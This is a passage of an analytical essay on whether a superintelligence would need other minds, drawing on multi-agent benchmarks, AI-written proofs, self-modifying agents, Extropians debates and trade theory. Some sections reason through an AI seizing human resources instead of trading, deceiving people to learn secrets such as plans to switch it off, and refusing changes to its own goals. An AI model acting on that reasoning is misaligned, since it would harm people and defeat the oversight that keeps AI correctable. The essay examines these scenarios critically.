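Even if the hypothesis is right and strong reasoning does need several conflicting perspectives, one network supplied all of them. It needed no partner with its own memory, its own interests or the ability to leave. Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind simulating such a discussion. The distinction hardly matters for the prospect of a lone superintelligence, because either way a single system generates the whole discussion.

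### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A more direct test compares several AI agents that talk to one another with one agent working alone. In 2025 Anthropic built a research system in which a lead agent splits up a question and passes the parts to other agents. According to t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv*, the system beat a single agent by more than 90% in the company's own tests, but it used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) as an ordinary chat. Anthropic attributed most of the gain to the extra computing, so the result is only weak evidence that agents benefit from working with others.

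In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team. The single agent and each team as a whole had the same limit on thinking tokens. They tested four models on questions that require linking several facts. The table shows average accuracy at three of the six token limits.

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
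|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Workers taking successive steps | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Workers on parallel subtasks | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Workers with different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Two debaters | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Several answers and a judge | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

The teams' lead at 100 tokens means little, because no system can reason usefully in so few tokens. At 1,000 tokens the single agent is clearly ahead. At 10,000 it leads three of the team designs by less than a point, so it is fairer to say it matches them. With the strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beats the single agent on the harder set of questions, by 45.8% to 42.8%.

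Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect teams to do worse. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that members of a team write on the basis of C. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I(Y; C) measures how much C reveals about Y. Summarising or discussing some material cannot add information about the answer that the material did not already contain. An ideal reasoner with all of C would therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the messages.

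The theorem is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. A model also produces its chain of reasoning from the question, so by the same argument that reasoning could never help, yet it helps a great deal. Real models don't extract all the information they are given. Tran and Kiela allow for this, and predict that teams will catch up when a single agent uses its material poorly. They tested this by replacing some of the text with random words. With 30% replaced, the single agent was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, the team working in successive steps did better.

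Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined whether teams of agents outperform a single agent, using nine published studies with 516 different team set-ups. Many of the studies compared a team with one agent that answered only once. A fairer comparison lets the single agent answer several times independently and takes the majority answer. Teams beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against the majority vote. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than majority votes or other methods with a matched budget.

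In a particularly clear example from the nine studies, debate made five agents less accurate. They were right 71.5% of the time after debating, while a simple vote among them before any discussion scored 74.7%. Debate looks like a success if it is compared only with a single answer, which was right 67.0% of the time.

Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits to begin with, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, so the average does not describe the whole literature. The paper's explanation of how discussion can hurt is more useful. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. The group's accuracy then moves towards

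a / (a + b).

If a is 30% and b is 10%, the group's accuracy moves toward 75%, so a group that starts at 60% will improve and one that starts at 80% will get worse. The formula assumes that these probabilities stay the same however many colleagues disagree, which is surely too simple. In the paper's experiment with a small Llama model, debate ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents that answered without communicating.

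*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched computing budgets. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of a task. On average the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could read the news while others went through company filings and operations. In a crafting game where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and the worst scored 17.0% compared with the single agent's 56.8%. Members of these teams looked up recipes and checked inventories that a single agent could see at a glance.

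Sandberg's message had more or less predicted this. Several searchers do well when there is a lot to search and they can work separately, but badly when they must keep communicating. Cooperation also uses more resources as the group grows. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications together used the fewest tokens per agent in teams of about eight, and that larger teams used more both per agent and in total. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the applications, but the resources needed to cooperate are half of Sandberg's condition.

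Sajjadi Mohammadabadi writes that communication can still help when the members hold different information, when an outside check can catch their mistakes, or when they are different models that make different kinds of mistakes.

The test most relevant to the worry that copies share the same blind spots was a small exploratory one that mixed two different models. Mixing them made their errors less alike but raised the accuracy of their joint vote by only 0.3 points. Giving agents different information did not help the small Llama model either. When five agents each saw only part of the evidence, they got 18.2% of the questions right after debating, worse than guessing among the four options, while one agent with all the evidence got 92.5%. The agents in the team rarely told each other everything they knew.

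The studies cannot rule out that a superintelligence would gain from discussion with other minds, because much more capable agents might share information better and none of these tasks resembles a scientific career. They do show that agents do not reliably gain from discussion, and that much of the apparent benefit of working with others has come from using more computing.

### A thousand provers and a single prompt

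In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a far larger task than those in these benchmarks. The agents used Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. The work took 11 days and about six billion tokens of output, and the proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The only human mathematical input was occasional instructions about what to do first.

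The early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The work succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements that humans and agents can work on in parallel. The agents could see from this shared record what others had proved and what was still missing. Evans and his co-authors can fairly cite this as support for their view that AI builders should put as much effort into institutions as into agents.

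The next run needed less help. As the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), Anthropic gave the task to one lead agent and 999 helpers, and they finished in 28.7 hours. Nobody told them how to organise themselves, but within ten minutes the lead agent had set up a shared database for assigning tasks, exchanging notes and recording finished work. One agent had put the chance of completing the hardest part at under 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they split it into 2,418 subtasks, some nested ten levels deep. Anthropic had supplied 47 lemmas from the first run, so the two times are not directly comparable.

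Other companies have had similar success. In *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, Mehta describes how the start-up's agents translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of checked code. Axiom's staff imposed only a loose hierarchy, and the agents found many of their own tasks.

The formula for group accuracy suggests why these teams succeeded where the teams in the benchmark studies often failed. Lean rejects a wrong proof however many agents favour it, so b is close to zero and the group's accuracy approaches 100%. The work also divides into thousands of statements that different agents can prove at the same time.

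However, all the agents in both Fermat runs were Claude. A thousand copies of one system divided up an enormous job and finished it, as a lone AI would with a large project. The runs show that organisation matters, but they are no evidence that it must include anyone else. They also followed a proof that humans had already found. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A defender of the social view could say that Andrew Wiles and the mathematicians before him supplied the ideas, and the copies only had to write them out in full.

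That defence is harder to maintain after October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a single unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day. The manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

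For most problems, the model worked from a single prompt, so nobody suggested an approach or pointed out a mistake along the way, though it could have pursued many attempts in parallel before answering. On the social view, other minds should matter most for discovery, where a fresh perspective is worth more than extra labor. In these cases, however, large teams of agents checked known results, while one model found new results working almost alone.

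The comparison isn't perfect. Writing out the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a much bigger job than solving a typical open problem, so it needs more workers. The OpenAI model also made no reported progress on about nine in ten problems, and a group of differently trained models might have solved some of those.

### Learning from people and needing them

The rest of the essay's argument is that language models owe their intelligence to human society. This is true, and it would probably be true of any superintelligence that grew out of them. But owing intelligence to the people who wrote the training data is different from still needing people. Someone who learned to read from a teacher can go on reading after the teacher has died. Similarly, the text already exists, so an AI could keep using it without the people who wrote it.

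The AI would keep needing human minds if it could improve only by learning from new human thought. The training experiments suggest otherwise, at least for some subjects. After pretraining, the small Qwen model went from near zero to 58% on Countdown with feedback only from a rule that checked the arithmetic. In mathematics, Lean can provide such feedback at any level of difficulty. Physical experiments could provide it in the sciences, though more slowly.

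The social view is more convincing for questions that can't be settled by running a program, such as whether an interpretation of history is sound or a constitution is wise. People deal with such questions largely by exposing their ideas to critics who don't share their assumptions. A superintelligence surrounded only by its own copies might agree with them unanimously on a mistake, as the debating Llama agents did, and have nothing outside itself to reveal it. Hall's worry about the individual who becomes set in his ways applies here.

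Even then, the critics would not have to be independent. An AI that knew about this weakness could train new systems on different material, or reward them for finding faults in its work. It is harder to say whether a mind can deliberately create critics different enough to notice what it has missed, and none of these experiments tested that.

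## The case that a superintelligence could do without other minds

The central idea of the self-sufficiency view is that a mind that could create its own critics could perhaps create anything else it lacked. Yudkowsky gave the fullest account of this view between 1998 and 2002, in several essays and many messages to the Extropians list. He thought a superintelligence could write new abilities for itself and would feel no need for company unless somebody had built that need into it.

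### Writing the missing abilities

People specialise partly because they can't redesign their own brains. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) considered a mind without this limit. The essay grew out of the comments on Vinge that Hanson collected, and much of it responds to More's doubt that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI.

Yudkowsky argued that a "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself, could only tune its existing abilities until it understood its own architecture. Then it could write new abilities or a better AI. He expected progress to stall before that point and "go all the way" after it. His example of stalling was EURISKO, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb but could not program itself for new subjects.

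Programming was one of his main examples. Humans have a visual cortex, so they can picture a rotating cube without doing any geometry, but they have no comparable organ for code. A seed AI could build one and perceive a program as directly as humans perceive a shape.

The essay doesn't discuss specialists or trade, but it implies that a mind that could write an ability for itself would have no reason to hire anyone for their skill, though it might still need their factory.

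Yudkowsky also thought that having more minds could not make up for a difference in quality. Six billion people may know a trillion words, he wrote, but that doesn't help them against an AI that has heard only a hundred and has worked out the concept of a letter. In October 2001, when another list member, Alex Bokov, described governments and corporations as collective intelligences, Yudkowsky replied, "A corporation of Neanderthals cannot outsmart a human." This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks enough ordinary minds will always match a better one. But the concept of a letter only helps with spelling a new word, and the AI would still have to learn the word's meaning from somewhere.

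How far self-improvement goes depends on how much each gain helps to produce the next. In Yudkowsky's account, a more intelligent AI writes more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. In a simplified version, each gain leads to another that is r times as large. If r is less than 1, a first gain of g eventually adds up to

g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r).

With r at 0.5, a first gain of 10 points leads to a total of 20, and then progress stops. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the AI keeps improving until something else stops it, such as a shortage of hardware. Yudkowsky expected the AI to cross this threshold when it understood its own architecture.

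He called his claim that no later obstacle would stop it "just a guess", and conceded several times that More could be right. He even offered a good argument for More's side, that nearly all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, which might mark a barrier for minds of every kind. He answered that genes and low-level processes of growth designed the human brain, not human intelligence, so our level may show only where those processes got stuck.

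The essay's argument is also compatible with an AI depending on others. Yudkowsky accepted that hardware would be roughly fixed in the short term, and that the AI could increase it sharply only once it could advance technology itself. He thought an unlucky combination of hardware and efficiency might keep an AI at the human level for up to ten years while it waited for faster computers. During that time, it would need the people who made those computers.

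### What self-rewriting systems do now

The obvious objection in 1998 was that no program had ever done this. Programs now rewrite parts of themselves, though none carries out the whole process of self-improvement on its own. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code and keeps an archive of variants for later versions to build on. A fixed procedure, written by humans, determined what it should improve.

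In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction by letting their agents also rewrite the part of the program that proposes changes. The agents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The researchers then took agents that had improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The agents were still good at producing better versions, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes improvements rather than the part that does the tasks.

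This is a modest version of what Yudkowsky described, since the agents got better at making improvements and that skill carried over to a new subject. The agents rewrote the program around their language model, but the model itself and the method of evaluation stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

A model can also change its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at Illinois and five other American universities let a model edit its own 27 billion weights, gave it graded answers to practice problems, and switched off its training tools. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of eight sessions the model withdrew its edit, and three smaller versions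 either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started again from the original weights, so the experiment measured g in the formula but provided no evidence about r.

The largest gain came from a strong model working on a weak one. GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a test of 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. But a much simpler mind must be easier to understand than one as complicated as your own.

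AI systems can invent architectures too. The newsletter article *Self-Improvement* reports that ASI-ARCH, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, autonomously ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 new designs for one component of language models, though it was not redesigning itself. Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, under human supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Yudkowsky's premise is much less speculative than it was, but his conclusion was about a system that does all of this to itself repeatedly.

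The point about specialists may hold even if a superintelligence can't rewrite itself, since developers already train a single language model in law, programming and mathematics.

### A mind with no outside world

On 31 July 1999, the list member Phil Osborn raised a different objection, that a solitary mind would go mad. He argued that conscious intelligence is open-ended, and that only constant feedback from the real world keeps it focused and sane. An isolated superintelligence would have to spend a lot of effort on staying sane. It would also enjoy its existence less, because a mind can see itself truly only through a relationship with another conscious being. Osborn compared this to a Hindu idea of God, who gives his creatures independence so that he can perceive himself through them. He conceded that designers could remove this need, but doubted that the result would be conscious or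 alive.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that Osborn was overestimating the harm done by a lack of relationships: "nobody understands me, probably nobody ever will, big deal". He also doubted that intelligence necessarily entails this harm, and suggested it could just be a quirk of evolved minds. He wrote that human minds need an external environment but minds in general do not. A programmer could turn any mind and its surroundings into a self-contained simulation, and a mind able to observe its own workings could get input of any complexity from them.

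Yudkowsky's argument from simulation shows at most that a mind needs nobody outside its own computer. The argument is that if a person stays sane in a village, a simulated person should stay sane in a simulated village. But the village has other people in it. If the person needs them, the simulation has to include minds of some kind, and its inhabitant is not alone.

Watching one's own thoughts is also a poor source of facts. A mind can use it to work out what follows from what it already knows, and in some subjects it can learn a lot this way. Some programs have reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by playing against themselves, which works because the rules determine who has won. But an AI can't learn from self-play whether a new drug damages the liver or how much copper lies under a particular hill. A mind cut off from the world might therefore stay sane and still be unable to learn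 most of what it wanted to know.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for building a benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) assumed that a seed AI would have read widely in archives of the internet, so it would not begin in isolation. An AI that wants to know more than it has read needs access to the world, but it doesn't necessarily need other minds, because telescopes, laboratory robots and drilling rigs can supply facts. Only facts about people have to come from people, and an AI needs those only if its goals or its safety depend on them.

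### Cooperation without separate interests

Osborn had assumed that cooperation brings economic efficiencies. Yudkowsky disagreed in the same reply, arguing that two similar minds waste processing by duplicating each other's functions. He accepted that the limited speed of light might force a very large mind to repeat some processing in different places. But he thought this would not produce separate individuals, because a personality is too complex to arise by accident.

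He dismissed duplication too quickly, since it let a thousand Claude agents work on Fermat's Last Theorem in parallel. But the agents didn't need separate interests to do this, which fits his claim that useful copying doesn't have to produce independent individuals.

Some futurists expected a society of selfish AIs to outcompete a group with shared goals, as capitalist countries had outperformed communist ones. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky replied that both kinds of country consist of people with their own interests, and that communism does badly at least partly because people don't have the values it expects of them. AIs that shared a goal could send resources to whichever AI used them best, without any AI wanting them for itself. They could run a market among themselves if that worked best, or use arrangements that selfish agents would never accept.

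This is a good reply to the claim that efficiency requires selfishness, but it is less convincing about how mistakes would be corrected. In a market, an investor who thinks everyone else is wrong can back that opinion with her own money, and sometimes she is right. AIs with a common goal could set aside resources for dissenters, but somebody would have to decide how much, and a system that was confident in its error might allocate very little.

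### Loneliness and fairness as adaptations

Den Otter argued in August 1999 that a superintelligence with no practical use for other minds would not miss them either. It would no longer need the human urge for company, he wrote, and would surely drop it. If it ever did want somebody to talk to, it could create a "mind child". He thought cooperation was for "the weak and limited, like us humans", and that peers would have no value to a superintelligence, or even negative value, since they would use up resources and might be hostile.

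Den Otter added that an immortal mind would not need to hurry and could take billions of years over a problem. Yudkowsky agreed about loneliness but not about patience, and called it a coin flip whether a superintelligence would feel any urgency. The disagreement matters because a mind that is in no hurry can do everything for itself, however slowly. Den Otter's claim about patience also conflicts with his own argument that a superintelligence would fear rivals, since that fear would give it a reason to hurry.

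In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky makes the general argument that complicated motives do not appear in source code by themselves. He imagines somebody punching an AI on the nose. A human would want to hit back before having time to think, because evolution produced that instinct long before anybody could follow the reasoning behind it. A young AI might merely notice that a fist had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. To reinvent retaliation, it would have to work out that the attacker meant to hurt it, and that hitting back might make people less likely to attack it in future.

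Retaliation was meant as an example of a general pattern. Loneliness, a sense of fairness and pleasure in company presumably also evolved because they helped our ancestors survive in groups. On this view, a designed mind would have these traits only if its designers put them in.

An AI might still act sociably while others can help or hurt it, because alliances are useful for almost any goal, even building a 200-foot cheesecake. But human friends often stay loyal when they no longer benefit, and Yudkowsky thought an AI would not develop this kind of loyalty unless somebody built it in. Without it, an AI would cooperate with its rough equals but stop once they could no longer help or hurt it.

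The best objection is that developers train a language model on human writing rather than writing its mind in source code. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* argues that learning to predict this writing teaches a model to simulate human-like characters, and that later training mostly refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. Human-like behaviour is therefore the default, and Anthropic says it would not know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like. The model may acquire a copy of the machinery that Yudkowsky expected to be absent, because the people who wrote the training text had it.

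There is some evidence of this inside the models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and identified the internal pattern that went with each emotion. They then had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and converted its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

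When the researchers strengthened the "blissful" pattern as the model read about an activity, the activity's rating rose by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. So these patterns influence what the model prefers, even if nobody set out to give it emotions. The high score for being trusted is weaker evidence of an inherited social motive, because Anthropic also trains Claude to be warm and to have good character.

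These findings don't show that the model can be lonely. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it feels anything, and they found no lasting emotional state in its neural activity, only patterns that track the emotion relevant at each point in the text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) therefore treats these patterns as emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions. Human loneliness, by contrast, lasts and leads people to seek company.

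Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, came closer to testing for that. He ran six models three times each with no task, told them they could do what they wanted, and gave them a memory and a way to message a human operator. Each run lasted ten cycles. Some agents started projects, some experimented on themselves, and others philosophised about their own nature.

The models varied widely in how often they messaged the operator. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run and Claude Opus 4.1 sent 7.7, but OpenAI's o3 sent only 0.7. In one run, o3 spent its time inventing an algorithm based on ant colonies, coding it and debugging it. The messages do not necessarily show a wish for company, since some agents were asking for information and the prompt had told all of them that the operator was there. Still, the differences support Yudkowsky's view that sociability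 depends on how a mind was made and does not come with intelligence. They also suggest that developers can make a model fairly sociable or fairly solitary without planning to.

Den Otter would reply that a superintelligence could delete whatever it had inherited. Yudkowsky agreed in his 1998 essay, where he predicted that emotions and arbitrary goals would break down as intelligence grows. In his 2001 book, he argues instead that an AI would judge any change to itself by its current goals, and so would refuse a change that defeated them. By that reasoning, an AI that valued company for its own sake would keep the desire, much as a parent would refuse a pill that stopped them loving their children. The later argument seems better to me, but it applies only to motives that are actually among the AI's goals. Anthropic also warns that longer training after the first stage may make future models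 less like human characters, so inherited motives may fade before any AI can protect them.

### Would it get bored?

Boredom might drive even a solitary mind to look for others. Yudkowsky addressed this in one sentence in 1998, saying that superintelligences don't get bored because they can delegate dull tasks to subprocesses. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he took the problem more seriously, treating boredom as a reaction to repetition and asking whether a very capable mind would find everything repetitive.

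A mind that could see its own lowest-level operations would see the same few steps over and over. Yudkowsky suggested that it switch off boredom for those steps, since our visual system doesn't tire of processing images. He did not want it to switch off boredom altogether, because a mind that could happily spend a thousand years carving table legs seemed to him no better than a machine.

Yudkowsky agreed that smarter minds tire of any given problem sooner. A human who has solved a Rubik's Cube would find a four-dimensional version a new challenge, but a smarter mind might see at once that it was the same puzzle. Even so, he argued that each step up in intelligence makes more new problems available than it makes boring, as the step from apes to humans did. The number of possible problems certainly grows fast, since there are 2ⁿ descriptions that are n binary digits long, and each extra digit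 doubles that number. But he admitted that he could not prove the same about problems a mind could understand and enjoy.

In the essay, Yudkowsky proposed increasingly complex multiplayer games as an outlet for the social emotions. He noted that altruism requires someone who wants something they can't get alone. A person could stage the rescue of a simulated character and adjust their own emotions to care about the outcome, but he thought this might be self-delusion and preferred a game with real people.

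So some pleasures need other minds, even on Yudkowsky's account. But he was writing about beings that keep part of the human emotional make-up, and said that this assumption made the discussion "rather shaky". A mind that enjoyed only hard problems could go on alone for as long as the problems lasted. In Szeider's experiment, all 18 agents found something to occupy them, but this is weak evidence because the system restarted them after each cycle whether or not they had anything left to do.

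### When exchange stops

In May 2002, Eugen Leitl told the list that beyond a certain threshold, humans and an advancing AI would stop exchanging information. They would live at different speeds, and the AI would lose its incentive to talk. The gap would then keep growing until the AI reached the physical limits of computation. Lee Corbin quoted this and fully agreed.

The difference in speed is the weaker reason to think a superintelligence could do without other minds. To a mind running a thousand times faster than ours, a person who took a minute to answer would seem to take almost 17 hours. That would be tedious, but the AI could do other things while it waited, and it could put questions to a million people at once. A long wait can also be worthwhile if the information is valuable enough, as it is for astronomers who wait years for a probe to send back pictures of a distant planet.

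A more serious problem is that an AI could lose its incentive to exchange information with humans. We have less to offer as an AI discovers more for itself, and this has already started in mathematics. If an AI still wanted facts about humans, it could often get them by studying us without telling us anything in return, as a biologist does with bacteria.

However, people can hide some of what they know, such as a password or a plan to switch the AI off. An AI would have a reason to question, bargain with or deceive them as long as such secrets could affect it.

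In the same message, Leitl called singletons "unphysical" and asked why people always assumed there would be just one individual, when he expected a fast-growing population after the threshold. Corbin thought a network that made the breakthrough would hold together for at least the first few days. So even if both were right about humans, a superintelligence might still have plenty to say to others of its own kind.

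## Whether trade pays for a mind that does everything better

Leitl and Corbin expected exchange between humans and an advancing AI to stop. The theory of comparative advantage, which Sandberg had brought into the argument in 1999, seems to imply that it could continue, because even a producer that is better at everything can gain from trade. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the gain is large enough to bother with, or that the stronger side has no more profitable option.

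### An hour of designs or parts

Suppose an AI can make 100 designs or 100 parts in an hour, and a human firm can make 1 design or 10 parts. The AI has an absolute advantage in both goods because it makes either of them in less time. But it can't make designs while it makes parts, so it gives up one design for each part. The firm gives up only a tenth of a design for each part, so it has a comparative advantage in parts.

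| | Designs in an hour | Parts in an hour | Designs given up per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Human firm | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

Any price between 0.1 and 1 design per part leaves both sides better off. At half a design per part, the firm can spend an hour making 10 parts and trade them for 5 designs, whereas it could have made only 1 design itself in that time. The AI spends three minutes making those 5 designs instead of six minutes making the parts, which leaves it three minutes to make 5 more designs.

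The theorem doesn't determine the price the two will agree on. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that when people and AI trade, both gain, but one may gain far more than the other. At 0.11 designs per part, the firm would earn 1.1 designs for an hour's work instead of 1, and the AI would keep almost all the gain.

### Two ways to lose the gain

The AI is better off making the parts itself if it needs more than the three minutes to find the firm, agree on a price, explain what the parts should look like and check the result.

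Explaining a job to people might be harder for an AI than doing it. Daniel Filan gave an example in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an interview with a law professor who defends trade between humans and AIs. An AI might want to hire people to sweep around its server racks, but the racks might be so finely tuned that people could touch some parts only with one kind of broom and other parts not at all. Salib agreed that difficulties like this prevent trades. However, the AI could leave the explaining to a small program that needs little compute, which would save its own more valuable time.

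As the AI improves, its gain from trade depends on which goods it gets faster at making. If it becomes ten times as fast at both, it still gives up one design to make a part, and the purchase still saves it 5 designs. But it can now make 5 designs in 18 seconds, so a minute of bargaining would take longer than the trade saves. If it becomes ten times as fast at designs only, it gives up ten designs to make each part, and the same purchase saves it 95. A more capable AI therefore has more to gain from trade only if it has improved unevenly. Even then, an hour of the firm's work can never save it more than the six minutes it would have spent making the parts.

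The AI could also seize the firm's land, electricity and machinery, which it might have a use for. If the resources the firm uses in an hour could run the AI for more than three minutes, the AI gains more by seizing them than by trading, ignoring any losses from the conflict. A more efficient AI gains more from seizure, because the same electricity runs it for longer.

### What the theorem assumes

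The theorem compares trading with not trading, and leaves out conquest. It assumes that each producer has a fixed stock of labour and other resources, that everyone's property is secure, and that the better producer can't easily make more of itself. These are reasonable simplifications for trade between countries, which economists usually use the theorem to explain, because a country can't copy its workforce and invasion is usually expensive.

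The last assumption fails for an AI because copies of it are cheap. The assumption of fixed resources fails more slowly, as the AI spends its earnings on building more hardware. Property stays secure only while somebody can enforce the rules. Courts and armies might be able to enforce them against an early AI, but if nobody could stop a superintelligence, only its own motives would restrain it.

If copying the AI is cheap, the theorem still holds but is much less comforting. Suppose it costs a dollar to run one copy for an hour, and anyone can start another. A copy makes 100 parts in that time, so competition pushes the price of a part down to about one cent. Designs also cost a cent each, so the firm can trade one part for one design, which is the best price the theorem allows. The firm still has a comparative advantage in parts and can sell every part it makes, but it earns only ten cents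 an hour, which is too little for its workers to buy lunch.

### Hamburgers and cat videos

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set out the problem of seizure in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. In his example, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, which would have taken the person 20,000 joules to make. The AI gets the video for the 10 joules it used on the hamburgers, instead of the 20 it would have needed to make the video itself.

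Both sides prefer this trade to none. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the energy the person used to make one. Trade saves it 10 joules, while seizing the person's energy would give it 10,000. Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage protects only people who already have some other protection. If the AI's goals rule out theft, or it would lose too much by attacking, it will trade. Otherwise, the prospect of trade does not make people any safer.

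However, he overstates the temptation. He imagines that the person can make 100 videos a day and the universe lasts only one day, and says the AI would attempt a seizure even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. But by his figures, a day's trade saves the AI 1,000 joules and a successful seizure gains it a million. Assuming the AI loses only the trade if it fails, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in 1,000.

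He also claims that a longer future would make the AI accept even worse odds. But the gains from trade also grow with time, so a longer future only makes the one-off costs of a fight matter less. Even with these corrections, the people in the example wouldn't be safe, because the AI would gamble on odds of one in 1,000.

Strong countries mostly don't seize the resources of weak ones. In the AXRP interview, Salib said the United States could take Guatemala's natural resources without serious military resistance, but that war is costly and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. Armstrong gives several reasons why the comparison with countries fails. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, and most of what a conqueror gains is infrastructure, which is hard to rebuild, and people, who are hard to win over. Public opinion also discourages conquest. An American conqueror would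 still need Guatemalans to grow the coffee, while an AI with capable robots would need only the land.

### Iron for carbon

Two superintelligences of similar strength could not easily rob each other, so they would have a better reason to trade if either had something the other wanted. Bradbury had argued in 1999 that only designs would be worth sending between stars. By June 2001 he was even more doubtful, and wrote that interstellar trade was mostly pointless because moving significant amounts of matter or information so far would take too many resources. A superintelligence might hold more than 10⁵⁰ bits of knowledge, and sharing a sizeable fraction of it would take extraordinary resources. He compared the likely contact between two of them to his own dealings with a poor farmer in Sri Lanka, whose food might one day contain a few atoms from Bradbury's skin.

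This is a poor measure of what a message is worth. A warning or the key step of a proof can be very valuable even if it contains only a tiny fraction of what the sender knows. Bradbury's argument is stronger against bulk trade than against occasional short messages.

He also wondered what the parts of a single superintelligence would trade with each other once it had used all the matter in its solar system. If every part had an equal share of matter and energy, he could think only of loans, in which one part gives up three units of thought today in return for four tomorrow.

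In a later message, Bradbury imagined people spread through the solar system with enforceable property rights, and expected them to compete only in the virtual realm. Dai replied in May 2002 that if he had iron and wanted carbon, he would rather trade with someone who had carbon and wanted iron than transmute the elements, so there would be competitive markets in raw materials at least. He was less certain about manufactured goods. If all superintelligences arrived at the same technologies, none would have a comparative advantage in making anything, but Dai saw no reason to assume their technologies would be the same.

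The iron and carbon example is stronger than any part of the argument about human labour because it doesn't depend on a difference in ability. Two perfect minds would still gain from the swap if each owned what the other lacked and they lived close enough together. Trade in manufactured goods is more fragile because it lasts only while each side has a technique that the other can't discover, buy or copy, and very capable minds would presumably be good at all three.

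Dai's message also shows that trade between equals depends heavily on security. Bradbury thought a superintelligence would readily give up spare computing time to someone with a better use for it. Dai pointed out that anyone who ran their thoughts on a competitor's machine would leak information, unless there was an efficient way to compute with encrypted data.

He also considered a universe in which there are always weapons with no defence against them. Each superintelligence would then want to hide, wrapping its star in a shell and dumping its waste heat into a black hole. If one found another without being noticed, it could kill the other and take its resources. Advertising iron for sale would therefore be dangerous, because it could reveal the seller.

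### Trade with humans as a lasting arrangement

Since 2024, several writers have argued that trade between humans and AIs could last much longer than most people assume. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that humans and AIs with different goals would otherwise each have a reason to attack first, and that these rights could let both sides grow rich by trading. Their argument covers AIs at least as capable as humans, not all of which would be superintelligences.

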